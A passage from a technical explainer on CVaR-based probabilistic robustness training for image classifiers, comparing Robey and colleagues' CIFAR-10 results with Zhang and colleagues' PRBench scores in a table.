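Lowering ε moves the training objective towards the worst case. In theory, ignoring a small fraction of perturbations can greatly reduce the accuracy sacrificed for robustness. For two Gaussian classes and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball, Robey and colleagues prove that when ε > 0, the accuracy lost by the best linear classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. The loss shrinks because a random perturbation in many dimensions rarely points in the one direction that changes the classifier's score. When ε = 0, the loss does not vanish as d grows.

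The number u is hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with the CVaR of the loss:

minimise α + E[max(0, loss − α)]/ε over α.

This inner problem is convex in the single number α for any network. For each batch of examples, the algorithm draws random perturbations and adjusts each example's α until about a fraction ε of the example's losses exceed that α. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the losses above α. This outer problem is nonconvex, as in ordinary training.

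Training does not give a certificate because it estimates the CVaR from a limited number of perturbations, uses the same examples to choose the weights, and minimises an average over examples, which can hide individual failures. Nonconvexity is not the obstacle, since a guarantee can hold for any weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an exact CVaR below ln 2 (about 0.69) for one image would imply a failure probability of at most ε for that image. A user who wants a certificate can run the zero-failure test on the finished network with fresh noise, which takes 1,146 runs per image for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001.

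### Does CVaR training help?

On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of radius 8 pixel steps, Robey and colleagues measured the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of perturbations. CVaR training reached 88.6%, compared with 79.2% for standard training and 82.9% for the best adversarial method. Its clean accuracy was 93.8%, almost as high as with standard training, but fell to 0.7% under adversarial attack.

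Zhang and colleagues obtained less favourable results in PRBench. Their noise scores exclude images that the network misclassifies when clean. Robey and colleagues' code includes these images, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a possible inconsistency. Multiplying the PRBench scores by clean accuracy makes them nearly comparable with Robey and colleagues' scores. The table gives the adjusted scores for the ResNet-18 networks in PRBench, at almost the same noise radius.

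| Training | PRBench, correctly classified images | PRBench, all images | Robey and colleagues, all images | PRBench, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8% | 85.2% | 79.2% | 3 |
| With random noise | 94.9% | 89.4% | 79.2% | 3 |
| CVaR | 92.6% | 83.2% | 88.6% | 61 |
| Against PGD attacks | 98.0% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 30 |

The choice of images explains most of the difference for adversarial training, where the two studies agree when all images are counted, but it does not explain the difference for CVaR. In PRBench, CVaR training did worse than adding one random perturbation to each training example, and took about twenty times as long. The two studies also disagree about how much that simpler method helps, so the training settings probably matter a great deal.

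CVaR training had the smallest gap between training and test images in robustness to noise of radius 0.03, at 3.9 percentage points compared with 11.4 for training against PGD attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to a smoother training objective. Under stronger noise of radius 0.12, however, the CVaR-trained network kept the correct answer for 68% of perturbations, compared with 95% for the network trained against PGD attacks.
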